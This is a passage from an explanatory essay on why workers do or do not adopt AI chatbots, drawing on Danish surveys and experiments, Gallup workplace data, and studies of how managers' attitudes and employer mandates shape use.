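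The Danish health panel described earlier gives better evidence about people who had not yet used AI. Its figures imply that about 31% of people who thought in 2022 that AI's benefits in healthcare outweighed its risks had tried ChatGPT by 2024, compared with about 13% of everyone else. Attitudes therefore predicted who would try it, although most people with favourable views still had not. People with favourable views may also have been younger or had jobs where ChatGPT was more useful.

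### An experiment on 18,000 Danish workers

If attitudes decide who adopts AI, changing them should change use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested this with Statistics Denmark in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, lawyers, teachers, office clerks and software developers. They invited 100,000 people and received about 18,000 complete responses. About half of the workers had used ChatGPT, and 40% had used it for work.

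The experiment had four steps:

1. Workers looked at six typical tasks from their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needed for each, without lowering the quality.
2. A randomly chosen group saw expert estimates beside their own, with a short explanation of each. The control group saw only a summary of its own answers.
3. Everyone said how much time ChatGPT could save them personally and whether they planned to use it in the next two weeks.
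4. Two weeks later, the researchers asked what people now believed and whether they had used ChatGPT.

The researchers had produced the expert estimates with a GPT model, then checked them against their own judgments and with Danish industry specialists.

Showing workers the expert estimates closed about 15% of the gap between their beliefs and those estimates, and more than half of that effect remained two weeks later. But among the 4,051 people in the follow-up analysis, those who had seen the estimates were no more likely to have used ChatGPT. They had not been significantly more likely to plan to use it either.

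Women responded more than men at first. They closed 22% of the gap, compared with 9% for men, and became somewhat more likely to plan to use ChatGPT for their tasks. Two weeks later, the effect on women's beliefs had shrunk to about the same size as the effect on men's, and women had not used ChatGPT more.

The result is less surprising because beliefs changed only slightly. An accountant might have thought ChatGPT could halve the time for one of her six tasks when the experts thought it could do so for four. On the paper's estimates, seeing the experts' answers would raise the share of her own tasks she thought it could speed up by only about five percentage points.

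The expected effect on use is even smaller. In the control group, workers whose estimates were 50 percentage points higher relative to the experts' were about 7 points more likely to use ChatGPT over the next two weeks. Closing 15% of a gap that size should therefore raise use by about 1 point. The margin of error for such a worker was roughly 3.6 points either way, so the experiment could not have detected a 1-point rise, but it does show that a few sentences about time savings will not turn many non-users into users within two weeks.

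### The barriers workers named

Workers who had used ChatGPT and workers who had not held similar beliefs about how much time it could save. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, the published version of their research, Humlum and Vestergaard report that workers who had used it thought it could halve their time on 32.6% of tasks, compared with 30.6% for those who never had. But for the tasks on which they expected these savings, workers who had used ChatGPT before planned to use it in 36.3% of cases, while those who had never used it planned to in only 3.3%.

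The researchers asked workers why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they thought it would save them a lot of time. The most common answers were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% said they feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Financial advisers and lawyers, who handle sensitive information, more often cited employer restrictions, while teachers more often said they needed training.

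The engineers in the Copilot trial likewise named practical obstacles about twice as often as a low opinion of the tool. Both results support the view that working conditions matter more than attitudes, but the Danish answers may overstate the difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that when workers say they need training to use ChatGPT, part of the reason is reluctance, since the tool is easy to start using. Only 13% of workers who had used ChatGPT and expected large savings said they needed training first. When the researchers offered information sheets on using ChatGPT for specific tasks, 55% of workers signed up but only 18% opened the material. Some may have been too busy, but a lack of training materials can't easily explain the rest of the gap.

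The question about barriers also left out many of the people most likely to distrust ChatGPT, because the researchers asked it only about tasks on which workers expected ChatGPT to save a lot of time at equal quality. A lawyer who thought ChatGPT would invent cases would probably have said it could not save her much time, so the researchers would not have asked what was stopping her from using it. The listed reasons included confidential data, which concerns trust in the company behind the tool, but not fear of wrong answers. Elsewhere in the survey, that fear was one of the main reasons workers gave for expecting to gain less from ChatGPT than the average person in their job.

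For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether trust affects adoption. It changed beliefs about time savings, which are part of perceived usefulness, and people can find a tool useful without trusting it. To test trust directly, researchers would need to give people evidence about errors or data protection and see whether their use changed.

Two weeks may also be too short to see an effect of beliefs on adoption. A worker who became convinced of ChatGPT's value could not have persuaded her employer to lift a ban or arrange a course in that time. If beliefs work through such changes, their effect might take months to appear.

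Employers' policies changed over the following year. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses surveys from late 2023 and 2024 covering 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. By then, most employers encouraged chatbot use, many had their own chatbots, and training was common. The study found that these efforts raised adoption and narrowed the differences between demographic groups. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in these occupations have introduced chatbot initiatives.

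These results fit the barriers workers had named earlier. If the lack of training and permission had only been an excuse, providing them should have made little difference. But this was not an experiment, and a company whose staff already liked ChatGPT might have been quicker to pay for it. Attitudes would then have helped create the working conditions.

### Non-users whose employers provide AI

People whose employers already provide AI offer a different test, because lack of access cannot explain why some of them don't use it. In February 2026, the American polling and consulting company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* gives the following results for organisations that make AI available.

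| Reason for not using AI, or not using it more | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for working the current way | 46% | 36% |
| Concern about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethical opposition to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Belief that AI cannot help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Attitudes are much more prominent here than in the Danish answers. Non-users differed most from infrequent users in their ethical opposition and doubt that AI could help. The ethical objections may include the principled refusal described earlier, but a single survey item cannot show what people objected to. The shares of non-users who named an ethical objection and a doubt about usefulness add up to 82%, so at least 18% named neither.

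Some of the doubts about usefulness could accurately reflect the person's job. A nurse who spends her shift moving and washing patients may be right that a chatbot cannot help with most of it. Gallup also found that 67% of leaders in these organisations used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees without management duties. Leaders do more of the writing and planning that AI tools suit.

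Working conditions were still associated with large differences in AI use. The next table shows how many employees used AI at least a few times a week, among those who strongly agreed with a statement about their workplace and among everyone else.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
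| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

Kemp writes that managers' support plays a critical role in "driving" employees' decisions, but the figures cannot establish that. Managers may encourage AI mainly in jobs where it is useful. An employee who uses AI every day also has more chances to notice her manager's support, while a colleague with no interest in it might not know the manager's opinion. Keen users may also have persuaded a doubtful manager to support AI. Gallup advises companies on management, so it has an interest in showing that managers matter.

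The importance of attitudes may depend on how many people have access, which would make the Danish and American results less contradictory than they look. Suppose a pharmacist adopts a chatbot only if she is willing to use it and her hospital allows it, and that willing pharmacists are no more likely than others to have permission. The table shows how many of 100 pharmacists would adopt it.

| | Willing | Allowed | Adopt | Adopt if 10 more were willing | Adopt if 10 more were allowed |
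|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few have permission | 60 | 30 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Most have permission | 60 | 90 | 54 | 63 | 60 |

When few pharmacists have permission to use a chatbot, making 10 more of them willing adds only 3 users, because most of the 10 still can't use it. When most have permission, the same change adds 9. A hospital that blocks chatbots would therefore learn little about future use from its pharmacists' opinions, but those opinions would predict use much better after it lifted the ban.

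In practice, a ban on AI does not stop everyone from using it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some people use AI secretly or against company policy. Employees willing to use AI may also ask for permission, or leave for an employer that allows it.

### How a manager's attitude becomes someone else's working condition

Managers often decide who gets AI tools, what staff may use them for and how much time they have to learn. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after adjustment for demographics and other workplace features.

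The study followed people over time, but the 27-point figure compares employees who saw a clear strategy with others who did not. It does not measure how a person's use changed after her employer announced a strategy. Employees who received useful feedback at work were also more likely to see a clear strategy, and Makridis thinks employees infer the strategy from how managers behave rather than from a formal policy. Two pharmacists in the same hospital could therefore give different answers because they have different managers.

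Since 2024, most of the growth in frequent AI use has come from people who already used it occasionally. A clear strategy may therefore do more to turn occasional users into regular ones than to persuade non-users to start.

Makridis explains the role of managers with a simple model in which a worker chooses the share of her tasks, *a*, for which she uses AI. She picks the value that makes the following as large as possible:

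*a* × *B* − *c*(*a*)

*B* is the benefit a professional gets from using AI for a task, and it rises with training and clear guidance. *c*(*a*) is the total effort and risk of learning to use AI for *a* tasks, and each added task increases it by more than the last. She keeps adding tasks until the effort and risk added by the next one equal *B*. If she believes her manager will forgive an early mistake, each task adds less risk, so she uses AI for more of them.

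In the model, two pharmacists who expect a chatbot to make the same number of errors can still differ in how much they use it. One might use it less because her manager would hold an error against her, while the other's manager treats errors as part of learning. A survey could record the first pharmacist's caution as distrust of AI, even though it comes from worry about her manager's reaction.

News about AI can change managers' own plans. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. In November 2025, they randomly assigned 1,995 people in the United States and the UK who supervised at least one employee to watch one of three videos of about two minutes. One covered evidence that AI raises productivity, another covered evidence that it could displace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

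The video about displacement reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for its use by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with the neutral video. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average on these measures. They also scaled back their hiring plans, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The fall in planned adoption seemed to come about equally from seeing fewer benefits in AI and seeing more risks.

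The productivity video had no significant average effect. Most managers already had a positive view of AI, and about three quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. Among managers whose teams used AI less often, the video increased willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The experiment measured stated intentions immediately after a video, and the managers might have changed their minds later. Some may also have guessed which answer was expected. The sample ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, so the result does not apply only to middle managers, the group the researchers had in mind. The experiment did not follow the managers' staff, so any conclusion about the staff is an inference.

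Suppose a head pharmacist reads about layoffs and stops supporting the chatbot she had planned to introduce. If Gallup's 34-point gap between employees with and without strong support from their manager were all causal, losing her support would mean three or four fewer frequent users in a team of ten. If only a quarter of the gap were causal, it would mean about one fewer. In either case, her attitude would have changed her staff's working conditions, and some of them would have stopped using the chatbot, or never started, without changing their own opinion of it.

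### When employers require people to use AI

Employers can also require staff to use AI, in which case adoption no longer implies a favourable attitude. Nguyen and colleagues note that company leaders often introduce AI with little input from employees, which can make employees worry about job security and managers' control. They suggest that future research examine such differences in power, along with rewards and punishments for using AI.

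A requirement can also produce a composition effect, this time among users. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 100 pharmacists choose to use a chatbot, and 5 of them distrust it, as do 35 of the 50 who don't use it. If the hospital then builds the chatbot into its mandatory prescription software, the share of users who distrust it rises from 10% to 40% without anyone's attitude changing. Distrust would have been a good predictor of who used the chatbot before the change, but it could not predict use afterwards because every pharmacist would be a user.

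Distrust could still affect how people use a required tool. A pharmacist who expects errors might check every suggestion, which could protect patients but cancel out the time saved. She might also accept suggestions only when her manager tracks how often she does, or enter a question only because she has to and then look up the dose elsewhere. In each case, her hospital would record her as a daily user.

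Some distrust might fade with practice, but people who have to use a tool may judge it differently from people who chose it. Students in the Copilot course had to use the tool for a project, and about as many reported losing trust in it as gaining it. Their experience is an imperfect guide to a workplace, where people may also resent the requirement or fear that the tool will replace them.

Gallup's question about how often people use AI does not separate those who chose to use it from those who had to. A hospital could ask its pharmacists whether their job requires the chatbot and whether they would keep using it if it became optional. If many daily users said they would stop, the hospital would know that its usage figures reflected the requirement more than confidence in the tool.
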